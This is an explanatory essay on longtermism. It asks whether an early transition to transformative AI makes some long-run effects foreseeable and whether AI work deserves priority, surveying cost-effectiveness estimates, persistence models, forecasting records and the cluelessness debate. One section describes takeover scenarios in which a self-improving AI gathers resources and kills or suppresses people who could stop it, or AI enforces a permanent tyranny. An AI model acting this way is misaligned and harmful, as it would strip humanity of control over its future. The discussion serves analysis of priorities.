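# Does near-term transformative AI make long-run effects predictable, and should AI come before other long-run issues?

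## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future matter most, or nearly most, in choosing what to do. A long-standing objection is that an action's effects fade with time, or that nobody can foresee them. One reply is that if artificial intelligence (AI) transforms the world within years or decades, and if how it arrives determines how things go from then on, people alive now can foresee some of the long-run effects of what they do. Some who give this reply also conclude from it that work on AI should come before work on pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, or improving institutions and values.

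A donor with $10,000 who wants to benefit people living centuries from now could fund research on keeping advanced AI systems safe, preparation against pandemics, or groups that try to make governments wiser and harder to corrupt. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) discuss a similar donor, Shivani, whose options include asteroid detection, pandemic preparedness and AI safety. In their view, her small budget makes little difference to the comparison, because a gift achieves roughly its share of what a large programme achieves. For example, if a $1 billion search for asteroids cuts the probability of an impact within the century by 1 in 120,000, her $10,000 cuts it by 1 in 12 billion. Improving institutions fits less neatly into the standard case for longtermism, which concentrates on a small set of risks, as Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note in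 *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They examine better moral values and institutions as one way the case might extend further.

The donor's choice depends partly on how large each problem is and partly on whether a gift made today would still have good effects in several hundred years.

### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who encounter the definition imagine something far too small. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did around the Black Death, the Scientific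 Revolution or the two world wars.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, acknowledges in *AGI* that definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes to score AI systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people. AGI could come well before transformative AI, because AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who still lacks experience, contacts and trust. He thinks such a system might need from six months to 20 years to become competent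 at senior work, depending on the job.

A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to different arrival dates for transformative AI or AGI. The range of plausible dates is often very wide. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, for example, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability, so a small change in the probability of a huge loss can matter a great deal. If a hundred trillion people have yet to live, a deliberately restricted estimate according to Greaves and MacAskill, then cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

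Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of what the future could have been. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would be such a loss. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control of the future against human wishes. On most views, it would also be such a loss, even if people survived.

A persistent state is a condition of the world that tends to last very long once the world has entered it. Extinction is the plainest example. Greaves and MacAskill use the idea to describe the circumstances in which an action's effects would not wash out, that is, fade in expectation as time passes. There must be at least two persistent states that differ in value. The world must not yet be in either, but must have some prospect of settling into one of them in the foreseeable future, and something people do now must change the probability that it settles into the better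 one. Suppose the two states are A and B, with long-run values V(A) and V(B), and that an action raises the probability of A by Δp at the expense of B. The long-run expected benefit of the action is then

Δp × (V(A) − V(B)).

Because both states last, the difference in value can be enormous, and even a tiny Δp may be worth paying for.

Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely than before. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman proposed this definition, and MacAskill calls it the best one available in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Much can still change after lock-in. For example, if the United States or China gained lasting dominance by building superintelligence first, its form of government might change many times over the following centuries, but the range of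 likely futures would have narrowed when it became dominant. MacAskill admits that no sharp line separates lock-in from lesser events that also have lasting effects.

### The two claims and their premises

The predictability claim is that an early AI transition gives some present actions foreseeable long-run effects. The priority claim is that AI should therefore come before other long-run issues, meaning problems that people work on mainly for their effects on the distant future.

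Calling a long-run effect "foreseeable" here is a claim about its expected value at the time of acting. It does not require knowing what the year 2500 will look like, which Greaves and MacAskill assume we cannot know. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of their paper gives one of its two main premises as "we can predictably and effectively improve the far future". In a later essay, MacAskill describes events that may soon have "extremely persistent path-dependent effects of predictable expected value". An effect qualifies if history could easily have gone without it, if it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's remaining life, and if learning of it should change one's estimate of how good the far future will be. MacAskill is not confident that such events will happen, but argues that they are likely enough to justify work on steering them.

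Set out step by step, the argument for both claims runs as follows:

1. Transformative AI may well arrive soon.
2. Its arrival will settle features of the future that last.
3. Actions now can change how it arrives.
4. We can tell which of those changes are improvements.
5. So some actions available now have foreseeable long-run effects.
6. Work on other long-run issues does less good, because AI makes it pointless or because AI work simply achieves more.

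Step 5 is the predictability claim, and the four premises before it are meant as its support. Adding premise 6 yields the priority claim.

Every premise is disputed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubts the early date and expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. Others accept the early date but doubt that anything will stay settled. One commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's short version of the essay, objects that those who fix their values forever will lose to those who can still change. Another doubts that a civilisation spread across many stars could stay in close enough contact to keep agreeing.

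The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argue in a blog post titled "The future of AI is already written" that present choices can do little to change the course of AI. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still influence which technologies come first.

Premise 4 is that we can tell improvements from harms. Philosophers who press the problem of cluelessness dispute this, because they worry that we have no justified view on which of two actions has the better total consequences. Preventing AI takeover is a less obvious improvement than preventing extinction, because, as MacAskill points out, AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. Calling takeover bad for the long run therefore means judging one civilisation worse than another. MacAskill suspects that most people will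 make that judgement, and sees no strong reason to allow it while refusing to judge, say, between American and Chinese dominance.

Critics of premise 6 say that AI may worsen other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, and that healthier institutions would help the arrival of AI go well.

Some of these doubts are more serious than others. If AI settles less than the people who study it expect, the difference between V(A) and V(B) shrinks. If nobody can do much to steer it, Δp shrinks. In either case, work on AI does less good than its supporters hope, though it might still be a reasonable bet despite a low chance of success. A mistake about which changes are improvements is worse, because it can reverse the sign of the whole product. The donor's gift would then harm the people it was meant to help, and would harm them more when the stakes are larger.

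The early date matters less to the predictability claim than to the priority claim. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would avert it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur. Neither figure depends on AI transforming the world in the next ten years. An early date does mean that today's donors and researchers act on the transition directly, leaving less time for others to undo or overtake their work. The date matters to the priority claim because it determines whether slower projects in other fields have time to produce results.

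Premise 6 combines two reasons that require different evidence. AI undercuts other work if it makes that work pointless. For example, a thirty-year plan to reform international institutions would achieve nothing if AI systems were running the world by the tenth year. AI outweighs other work if that work keeps all its value but AI work does more good. Showing that AI undercuts a particular project requires predicting what AI will do to it and when, while showing that AI outweighs other work requires comparing how much good the next dollar does in each field.

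Greaves and MacAskill's estimates illustrate outweighing. On their main assumption about the size of the future, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving a trillion lives, while $100 spent on pandemic preparedness adds about 200 million future lives in expectation. AI comes out ahead by a factor of 5,000, but the two estimates were made very differently. The AI estimate assumes well-targeted spending and rests on judgement because, they say, no hard quantitative evidence exists. The pandemic estimate assumes $250 billion of general spending on healthcare systems and uses a very conservative guess at what that would achieve. A programme aimed at the worst pandemics might do much better.

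### Holding one claim without the other

Someone can accept the predictability claim and reject the priority claim. Extinction is a persistent state whatever causes it, so if the long-run effects of AI safety work are foreseeable, those of preventing an extinction-level pandemic are probably foreseeable too, and by a shorter chain of reasoning. Predictability would then give no reason to put AI first, and a donor would still have to compare what $10,000 achieves in each field. The answer can change from year to year. Greaves and MacAskill based their case partly on neglect. When they wrote, the one major foundation with a focus on superintelligence was spending under $30 million a year on it. Further money usually does less good as a field's funding grows, so a donor who thought their argument sound in 2021 might reasonably give elsewhere once enough others had acted on it.

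One can also hold the reverse position, provided the priority claim drops the word "therefore". A person might think the state of the world in a thousand years is unpredictable and still put AI first for the sake of people alive today. Ord observes that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths before counting future generations. That figure doesn't depend on lock-in or persistent states. But focusing on people alive today changes how AI compares with other risks. A longtermist who expects humanity to recover from a pandemic that kills a hundred million people will regard it as a small loss beside extinction, whereas someone concerned only with the present generation must count all of those deaths at full weight. AI might still come first for the second person, but its lead over pandemics would probably be narrower.

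## The case that an early AI transition makes some long-run effects foreseeable

Most of what people do has little foreseeable effect on the world several centuries later. Those who think work on AI has predictable long-run effects have to explain why it would be an exception.

### Why most effects fade

The philosopher Thorstad asks in *The scope of longtermism* how often people face a choice whose best option is best because of its effects on the distant future. A choice counts only if those effects are larger in expectation than any available short-run benefit. He thinks such choices are rare, partly because large effects seldom last.

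Thorstad's evidence comes from researchers who look for lasting effects of past events. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, economists found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas that suffered most and those that suffered least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some events seem to have had longer-lasting effects. The African slave trade may have lowered trust and incomes in the regions it hit hardest, and the plough may have deepened the division of labour between men and women. But Thorstad points out that such findings are few and that other researchers dispute many of them. Most of the events also had short-run effects of similar importance.

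He infers that, for most actions, the probability of a long-run effect falls quickly as the effect gets larger. Suppose an action's possible long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance of an effect larger than fifty lives is then under one in a million, and enormous effects add almost nothing to the expected value.

An effect that does last may still have little expected value, because the good it might do offsets the harm it might do. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, or might kill her chief opponent. Thorstad reserves the phrase "washing out" for this kind of cancellation, whereas Greaves and MacAskill use it for fading over time. To show how poor foresight produces cancellation, he borrows a model from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Someone starts with no idea whether an action's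 long-run effect is good or bad, so their estimate is zero, with variance σ_U². They then receive a forecast that equals the true value plus a random error with variance σ_ε². Their new estimate should be the forecast multiplied by

D = 1 / (1 + σ_ε² / σ_U²).

If the error variance is 99 times the initial variance, D is 0.01, so a forecast of 1,000 lives saved should count as 10. An unreliable forecast therefore shrinks the expected effect but does not reduce it to zero.

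Thorstad adds that people can choose only among options they know about. For example, there may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness, on exactly the right days, would greatly improve the course of history, but a donor deciding among half a dozen charities has no way to find them.

Thorstad makes an exception for the search for dangerous asteroids. Since the 1990s, a group of American projects has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. Avoiding extinction can have lasting effects, astronomers have a good record of predicting the distant future, and scientists understand impacts well enough to model the damage. He doubts that work on AI qualifies for the same exception, because the evidence about its risks is thinner. He also poses a dilemma for anyone who works on existential risks. If the risks are high, a civilisation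 that escapes one catastrophe will probably fall to another, so escaping is worth less than it seems. If the risks are low, donors will struggle to find a catastrophe to prevent.

Someone who expects one dangerous period followed by lasting safety can avoid this dilemma, and many supporters of the predictability claim picture AI's arrival roughly that way. They can also question how well the bombing studies apply to AI, because those studies measured things that recover. People went back to Hiroshima and rebuilt it, which nobody could do after human extinction.

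### Steering between persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of some decisions wash out, but they deny this for a society deciding how to spend its resources. They argue that some of its options change the odds of entering one persistent state rather than another, such as survival rather than extinction. Superintelligence, or AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, could create other persistent states.

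Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways this could happen. In one, a human-level AI designs ever better versions of itself, gathers resources to pursue its aims, and kills or suppresses the people who might stop it. In the other, an authoritarian government builds superintelligence first and conquers the world. AI police and soldiers then prevent revolt, and the leader eventually hands power to an AI with the same goals. Greaves and MacAskill argue that either regime could last as long as civilisation because software does not age and can copy itself indefinitely. They cite an unpublished manuscript by Riedel for the claim about how long such control could last. People may want to restore the old order, as they would a bombed city, but these regimes could stop them.

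Their cost-effectiveness estimate for AI assumes a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and assumes that spending $1 billion would cut that risk by 1%, an absolute reduction of 1 in 100,000. The 0.1% figure is cautious, since the median estimate of the existential risk from human-level AI in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%.

Even on their restricted estimate of a hundred trillion future people, which assumes that nobody settles space and that no digital minds exist, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives. The same $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives, so AI safety does 4,000 times as much good. Their other two main examples, pandemic preparedness and asteroid detection, do less good than the nets, saving 0.02 and 0.00003 lives per $100. If the future is no larger than this, AI safety is the only one of the three examples that supports their argument.

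Treating the 4,000-fold lead as a raw forecast and multiplying it by a D of 0.01 would still leave AI safety 40 times better than nets. The 1% is the weakest figure because no survey or trial supports it. It also assumes that the money does good on balance, the assumption critics doubt most.

### Tarsney's model of effects that can still end

Persistent states can also end. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calculates how long an effect must last for long-run work to be the better choice. He imagines a charity that could spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would add 10,000 years of healthy life, or on work to reduce existential risk, such as research on pandemics from new pathogens. For the work on existential risk, he counts only the benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now.

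The research is meant to make it more likely that an intelligent civilisation still exists at that point. Tarsney calls this increase in probability p and deliberately sets it very low. He supposes that humanity could improve its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else. The $1 million buys about 20,000 of the 10^16 hours that people will work in that time, or two trillionths of the total. So p is two trillionths of one percentage point, which is 2 × 10^-14, or one in fifty trillion.

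Later events could still cancel the benefit. A war might destroy the civilisation that the research helped to save. Alternatively, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. Tarsney calls both kinds of occurrence nullifying events, because after one of them the state of the world no longer depends on whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If they happen at an average rate of r per year, the probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the research is then

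EV = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt.

Here v(t) is the value per year of having a civilisation rather than none. The integral starts 1,000 years from now and ends when the universe, or in one version the Earth, can no longer support life.

Tarsney tries two versions of v(t). In the first, people stay on Earth and v(t) is constant, at six billion years of healthy life per year. In the second, they spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and

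v(t) = v_e + v_s × n(t),

where v_e is the value produced on Earth, v_s the value produced around each settled star, and n(t) the number of stars reached. He assumes 300 million people per star. Because the settled region is a growing sphere, n(t) rises with the cube of time, although more slowly once settlers have filled the Milky Way.

The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the public health grant. Research is the better choice when the figure is above 1.

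| Nullifying events | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

If people settle other stars, research is the better choice as long as nullifying events happen less than about once every 7,400 years. Tarsney finds that plausible but far from obvious. If people stay on Earth, the events must happen less than about once every 83 million years, which he considers extremely demanding.

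He then argues against using single best guesses for such uncertain quantities. A one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle space, combined with a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events would then come no more than once in a million years, is enough to make the research worth about 47 times the health grant. But nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario, and even there the research has only a one-in-fifty-trillion chance of making the difference. Tarsney worries that this is fanaticism, meaning that tiny probabilities of vast payoffs determine the choice. He concludes that the case for long-run work is robust for someone willing to maximise expected value regardless, but that someone who distrusts tiny probabilities may have good reason to hesitate.

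Much of the difficulty comes from Tarsney's low value for p, which he admits could be too low by several orders of magnitude. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply that $1 million reduces the risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times his p. Neither work combines the two estimates. If we put their figure into his model and assume that everyone stays on Earth, long-run work beats public health as long as nullifying events come less often than once in about 170 years. Allowing for events between 2100 and the point where Tarsney starts counting changes the threshold to about once in 650 years. A reader who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what AI work achieves can therefore favor long-run work without assuming space settlement or an extraordinarily stable future.

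Tarsney also suspects that better institutions and values are less durable than protection from extinction. Later generations can undo a reform, or might have made it anyway, so r is probably higher for reforms. But if AI caused lock-in, making existing institutions very hard to alter, a reform that survived until then might last as long as civilisation.

### Why the date of lock-in matters

Tarsney keeps r constant over time, but for reforms and policies, the predictability claim holds only if r falls from a high level before the transition to a very low one afterwards.

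Suppose, using numbers invented for this report, that a campaign persuades governments to adopt a rule on testing AI models. Until some lock-in event, the campaign's effect has about a 5% chance of disappearing each year, because governments might repeal the rule or might have adopted it by then anyway. After the event, the effect almost never disappears. The probability that it survives until an event T years away is e^(−0.05T), which is about 61% for an event 10 years away and 0.7% for one 100 years away. The effect is therefore about 90 times as likely to survive until lock-in if lock-in comes in 10 years rather than 100.

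The gap depends heavily on the rate of loss. An effect has a half-life of 14 years at a loss rate of 5% a year and 69 years at 1%. At 1%, the probabilities are about 90% and 37%, so the early date multiplies the chance of survival by only about 2.5. An early lock-in therefore adds more to the expected persistence of fragile changes, such as a company's internal policy, than to that of changes that would have lasted anyway.

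The advantage remains even when the date is uncertain. If the transition is equally likely to come in 10 years or in 100, the effect has about a 31% chance of surviving until then at the 5% rate, and nearly all of that chance comes from the 10-year case.

These figures show only how likely an effect is to last until AI transforms the world, and they are the same for a harmful rule as for a helpful one. A rule that lasts that long might still have no influence on who holds power afterwards or what they value.

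The online question session *AMA* (Cotra, 2021) dealt with the same issue without numbers. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy and had recently drafted a report on AI timelines. A participant called MichaelA asked whether work done before transformative AI could have predictable benefits afterwards, other than by preventing earlier harms or improving the transition itself. For example, if the transition happened between 2050 and 2060, would earlier work on how institutions make decisions still help after 2060? MichaelA thought it might, because people who campaigned for democracy or against slavery before the industrial revolution did good that continued after it, and they could probably have predicted this.

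Cotra replied that she had not thought about this deeply. Her first intuition was that the most compelling reason to expect predictable effects lasting more than several hundred years is lock-in technology, which would pass on values and preferences more reliably than anything available now. One example was a space probe carrying instructions for creating the kind of digital life its makers valued, with error correction to stop those instructions drifting. She suggested that many people act as if they cannot influence anything after transformative AI because they expect it to speed up research and bring lock-in technology soon afterwards. Her median date for transformative AI was then 2055, so she was not assuming it would arrive within a few years.

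MichaelA broadly agreed, but thought that others exaggerated this view by treating the most compelling reason as the only one, and a substantial chance of early lock-in as a near certainty. MichaelA would still have put more resources into lock-in events before or around the transition than into ways of influencing later events that have nothing to do with AI, but thought it plausible that some resources should go to other routes, such as improving political systems that might influence a later lock-in.

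The abolition of slavery supports MichaelA up to a point. It has lasted in law through two centuries of upheaval without any lock-in technology. But two centuries is shorter than the period Cotra had in mind, and historians can pick out abolition because it succeeded. Many reformers of the same era probably felt just as sure of causes that failed.

### What forecasting records show

An early transition also shortens the forecast that a donor needs. The donor has to predict how a gift will change a transition that may be ten years away, rather than trace the gift's effects through several centuries. The donor must then rely on an argument that the results will last. Studies of forecasting can test only the prediction about the transition.

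Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been, and found it hard to learn much from the record. Many forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, with no explanation of what would count as one. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and often nobody had planned to check the results. It was also hard to tell difficult forecasts from easy ones. Tarsney cites a study by Shannon Fye and colleagues which found that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser is not convinced by how the study defined a random guess.

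Better evidence exists for shorter periods. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgement, specialists struggled to beat simple extrapolation when forecasting changes in leadership, policy and the economy one to five years ahead. Accuracy fell as the period lengthened, and Tetlock later wrote that it declined toward chance five years out. Muehlhauser compared the published scores for forecasts of one or two years with those for longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years, and found a smaller drop than Tetlock's description had led him to expect.

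The same project included some questions with much longer deadlines. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Forecasters estimated which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and, in 1997 only, whose borders would change. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as forecasters predicted further ahead.

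*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports forecasters' scores as the probability that they rated a randomly chosen case where the event happened as more likely than one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 even at 25 years, and generalists scored 0.89. Scores on borders were lower, at 0.86 for five-year forecasts, but did not fall below 0.75 over any period.

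These results count against the view that nobody can foresee anything 25 years ahead, but they give less support to forecasts about AI. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they acknowledge that it was easy to see that North Korea was likelier than Ireland to build a nuclear weapon. They also report that their samples were small, their measures of expertise were crude, and forecasters had little time to think. AI changes quickly, and a donor needs to know what difference a particular grant will make, which is harder to predict than which countries are likeliest to seek nuclear weapons.

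Forecasters who have studied AI risk disagree about it. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and "superforecasters" (skilled generalists) to estimate threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either group's views. At least one group must be badly wrong about the size of the risk, and the debate did not settle which.

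People also tend to misjudge how risks add up over time. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, independent of other years, which becomes a 63% chance over a century. Many people guess far less. A donor who made the same mistake about a fading effect would overestimate how much of it will remain by a distant lock-in event.

No comparable record supports the claim that the results of the transition would last. Thorstad notes that few economists or risk analysts are willing to make forecasts over centuries, and Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead. The longest-range forecasts in Tetlock's project, made in 1997, are estimates of the chance of nuclear war within 100 years, and nobody can fully score them until 2097.

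## The case that nobody can foresee the net effect of any action, work on AI included

A forecaster who correctly predicted how a grant would change the arrival of advanced AI would still not know whether the grant did good overall. That depends on everything that follows from the change, including effects nobody has thought of. Some philosophers and researchers argue that people have no justified view of the total effects of any action, including work on AI. If they are right, premise 4 fails, because we cannot tell which changes are improvements.

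### Simple and complex cluelessness

In 2016 Greaves distinguished a harmless form of cluelessness from a troubling one.

Simple cluelessness arises when an action has enormous unforeseeable effects but nobody has any reason to think they are more likely to be good than bad, or the reverse. Stopping to give a stranger directions, for example, delays the stranger by a minute, which may change which children the stranger later has, and so who lives in every generation after that. One of those people might become a tyrant, but walking on could just as easily lead to one. Because the evidence is the same on both sides, it seems reasonable to treat these effects as cancelling in expectation.

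Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable effects would tend to be substantially better than another's, reasons to think they would tend to be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Research that makes AI systems safer may be an example. It could prevent AI takeover, but it could also make AI companies complacent or help them build more powerful systems sooner. The arguments for these possibilities may not balance.

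Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that many of their priority rankings conflict with reasonable assumptions about how to act under deep uncertainty.

### The unawareness argument

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni set out the most detailed version of the challenge in a series of essays in 2025, and *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) restates it as three premises. The challenge rests on unawareness, which means being unable to conceive of some relevant outcomes, or able to conceive of them only coarsely.

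Unawareness differs from ordinary uncertainty. A roulette player does not know where the ball will land, but can list every pocket and what each one pays. "AI takeover", by contrast, covers very different worlds. In some, AI systems build a flourishing civilisation of their own, and in others they fill the galaxy with something worthless. Anyone who gives takeover a single value has to guess what those worlds are. There may also be outcomes that nobody has thought of.

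The normative premise sets a standard for choosing on impartial grounds, meaning for the sake of everyone affected, wherever and whenever they live. To prefer action A to action B on those grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb that favours A is enough only if there is reason to think the rule tracks total consequences. DiGiovanni admits that it is unclear what it means to "expect" something of an idealised self, and considers this one of the most promising places to attack the argument.

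According to the conceptual premise, someone whose understanding of actions A and B is coarse enough has no grounds for expecting A's idealised value to be higher than, lower than or equal to B's. The two actions are then incomparable, and picking a precise number or a rough best guess would be arbitrary.

The empirical premise is that we understand the total consequences of any two actions too coarsely to tell which action's are better. If so, impartial concern for consequences never justifies preferring one action to another.

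DiGiovanni thinks that people who can't foresee the net effect of their actions can still be guided by rules such as avoiding dishonesty or by virtues such as compassion. He also thinks they can trust their judgement about smaller matters, such as treating a headache, where they understand how their actions work and have succeeded in similar situations before. In his view, people trying to improve the whole future lack both that understanding and that experience of success, and they have a record of discovering considerations that reverse earlier conclusions.

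Participants in DiGiovanni's *AMA*, an online question session held in July 2026, disputed how bad that record is. Asked for a clear example of a reversal, DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to reduce beef consumption. Many people who cared about animals probably thought these campaigns were clearly good until they realised that diners might switch to eating smaller animals, and then more animals would suffer.

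The questioner was not persuaded that such surprises are common. People had known for many years about this problem and about the danger of drawing attention to powerful AI, the questioner said, and recent discussions among effective altruists seemed to be mostly more precise versions of those from 2016. DiGiovanni replied that people had known of some dangers only roughly, and had given them too little weight because they did not see how the harm would happen. Another participant thought a decade was too short to tell, and pointed to the alchemists who sought eternal life and discovered gunpowder.

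The questioner's observation weakens the argument, because if researchers have searched hard for considerations that would reverse their conclusions and now find few, that is some evidence that fewer remain. But their search has covered only what people today can conceive of, and the alchemists could have searched for a long time without thinking of artillery.

### Why a near event does not help

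Supporters of the predictability claim can reply that they need only foresee how their actions will affect the AI transition. DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest replies in theory, but he rejects it because he thinks people lack two things it requires.

To foresee the net effect of work on AI, someone would have to know which lasting outcome is better. Whether a future run by people would be better than one run by AI systems that took control depends on which people would be in charge, how carefully they would reflect before making their values permanent, and how they would treat other minds. If nobody from Earth settled space, an alien civilisation might do so instead, and its future could be better or worse than ours.

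They would also have to know that their work makes the better outcome more likely without doing greater damage elsewhere. Nobody has ever shaped the values of a superintelligent system. A programme meant to prevent takeover might also intensify a race between AI developers, which might lead to a war with new weapons.

Even if superintelligence arrives early, it will be no more familiar. Thorstad's formula for unreliable forecasts does not solve the problem either. It multiplies a forecast by a factor D between 0 and 1, which shrinks the forecast but keeps its sign, so it requires a forecast to start with. DiGiovanni denies that people have one for an action's total effect.

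He thinks the problem may not be permanent. In the *AMA* he guessed that people are getting slightly better at predicting the long term, because rapid progress in AI puts them in a better position to reason about what will govern the far future. But he doubted that even much more accurate forecasts over several years would be enough, since skill at those questions might not carry over. People would need far more information about the cosmos and a theory that captured the important influences in enough detail. He said sufficiently advanced AI might or might not supply these.

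### Expected value as a set of numbers

An ordinary expected value calculation uses one probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. DiGiovanni instead uses a set of distributions, P, containing every distribution that it would be arbitrary to exclude. Each distribution p in P gives an action an expected value, EV_p, so the action's value is a set of numbers.

Under the rule he adopts, known as maximality,

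A is better than B only if EV_p(A) > EV_p(B) for every p in P.

If A is better than B on some distributions and worse on others, neither action is better overall, and they are not equally good either. Suppose that A saves between 50 fewer and 80 more lives than B, depending on the distribution. If A saved one more life on every distribution, the range would become 49 fewer to 81 more. A would still be better on some distributions and worse on others, so the actions would remain incomparable. If they had been equally good, the extra life would have made A better. This is why DiGiovanni thinks that a little evidence in favour of an action often doesn't show which action is better.

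DiGiovanni said in the *AMA* that he has no complete test for which distributions belong in P, and that he thinks nobody has one for setting probabilities of any kind. He would start as if choosing a single distribution, and whenever the choice among several seemed arbitrary, he would include them all. This leaves the boundaries of P to judgement, so two careful people could disagree about whether the range of an action's expected values includes negative numbers.

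### A worked case

To show how the sign of an action's effect can change, DiGiovanni imagines a programme of AI safety research and four futures that might become locked in. In three of them, rogue AI systems, benevolent people or malevolent people settle space. The fourth covers everything else, such as human extinction or settlement by aliens. The programme's net effect is the change it makes to each future's probability, times that future's value, summed:

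Net effect = Σ Δp(future) × V(future).

The units are arbitrary, and the rogue AI future is worth between 0 and 1. The two versions of the calculation in the table differ only in the value of the benevolent human future.

| Locked-in future | Change in probability | Value, version 1 | Contribution | Value, version 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
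| Benevolent people | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent people | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Everything else | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0.0000 | 0.0 | 0.0000 |
| Net effect | 0 | | **+0.0058** | | **−0.0122** |

In both versions, the programme cuts the probability of a rogue AI future by two percentage points, as its supporters want. But lowering the value of the benevolent human future from 2.0 to 0.2 turns the programme's benefit into a harm about twice as large.

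The inputs are DiGiovanni's own guesses, which he describes as wild. Version 2 makes a benevolent human future worse than a rogue AI one, but the programme would still do harm if the benevolent future were worth somewhat more. If it were worth 1.0, compared with 0.7 for the rogue AI future, the net effect would be −0.0042, because only half of the probability taken from the rogue AI future goes to the benevolent one and almost all the rest goes to futures worth nothing. The programme does good only if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue AI future.

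His other examples change the programme's effects instead. In one, the programme cuts the probability of a rogue AI future by 0.2 percentage points. If all of that probability goes to benevolent people, the net effect is +0.0010. If only a fifth of it does, and the rest goes to other futures worth −0.2, the net effect is −0.0003.

A $10,000 gift could not change these probabilities nearly this much, but shrinking every change by the same factor would not alter the sign of the net effect. A small donor therefore faces the same problem as a large programme.

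The calculations show that the sign depends on quantities nobody knows how to measure, but not that every combination of guesses is reasonable. Someone with good grounds for valuing the benevolent future above 1.42, and for accepting the probabilities in the table, could conclude that the programme does good. For the two actions to be incomparable, DiGiovanni needs at least one combination in which the programme does harm to be reasonable enough to belong in P.

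### How wide the range should be

Greaves and MacAskill allow that probabilities may be imprecise but deny that the imprecision is this severe. On their restricted estimate, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives in expectation, and they think no reasonable set of probability distributions includes one on which it saves only 0.001. DiGiovanni answers that they greatly underestimate how such work could backfire. The 100,000-fold gap between their two figures is reassuring if the worry is that AI work achieves too little. It gives less protection against being wrong about whether the work helps or harms, because the size of the future multiplies harms as well as benefits.

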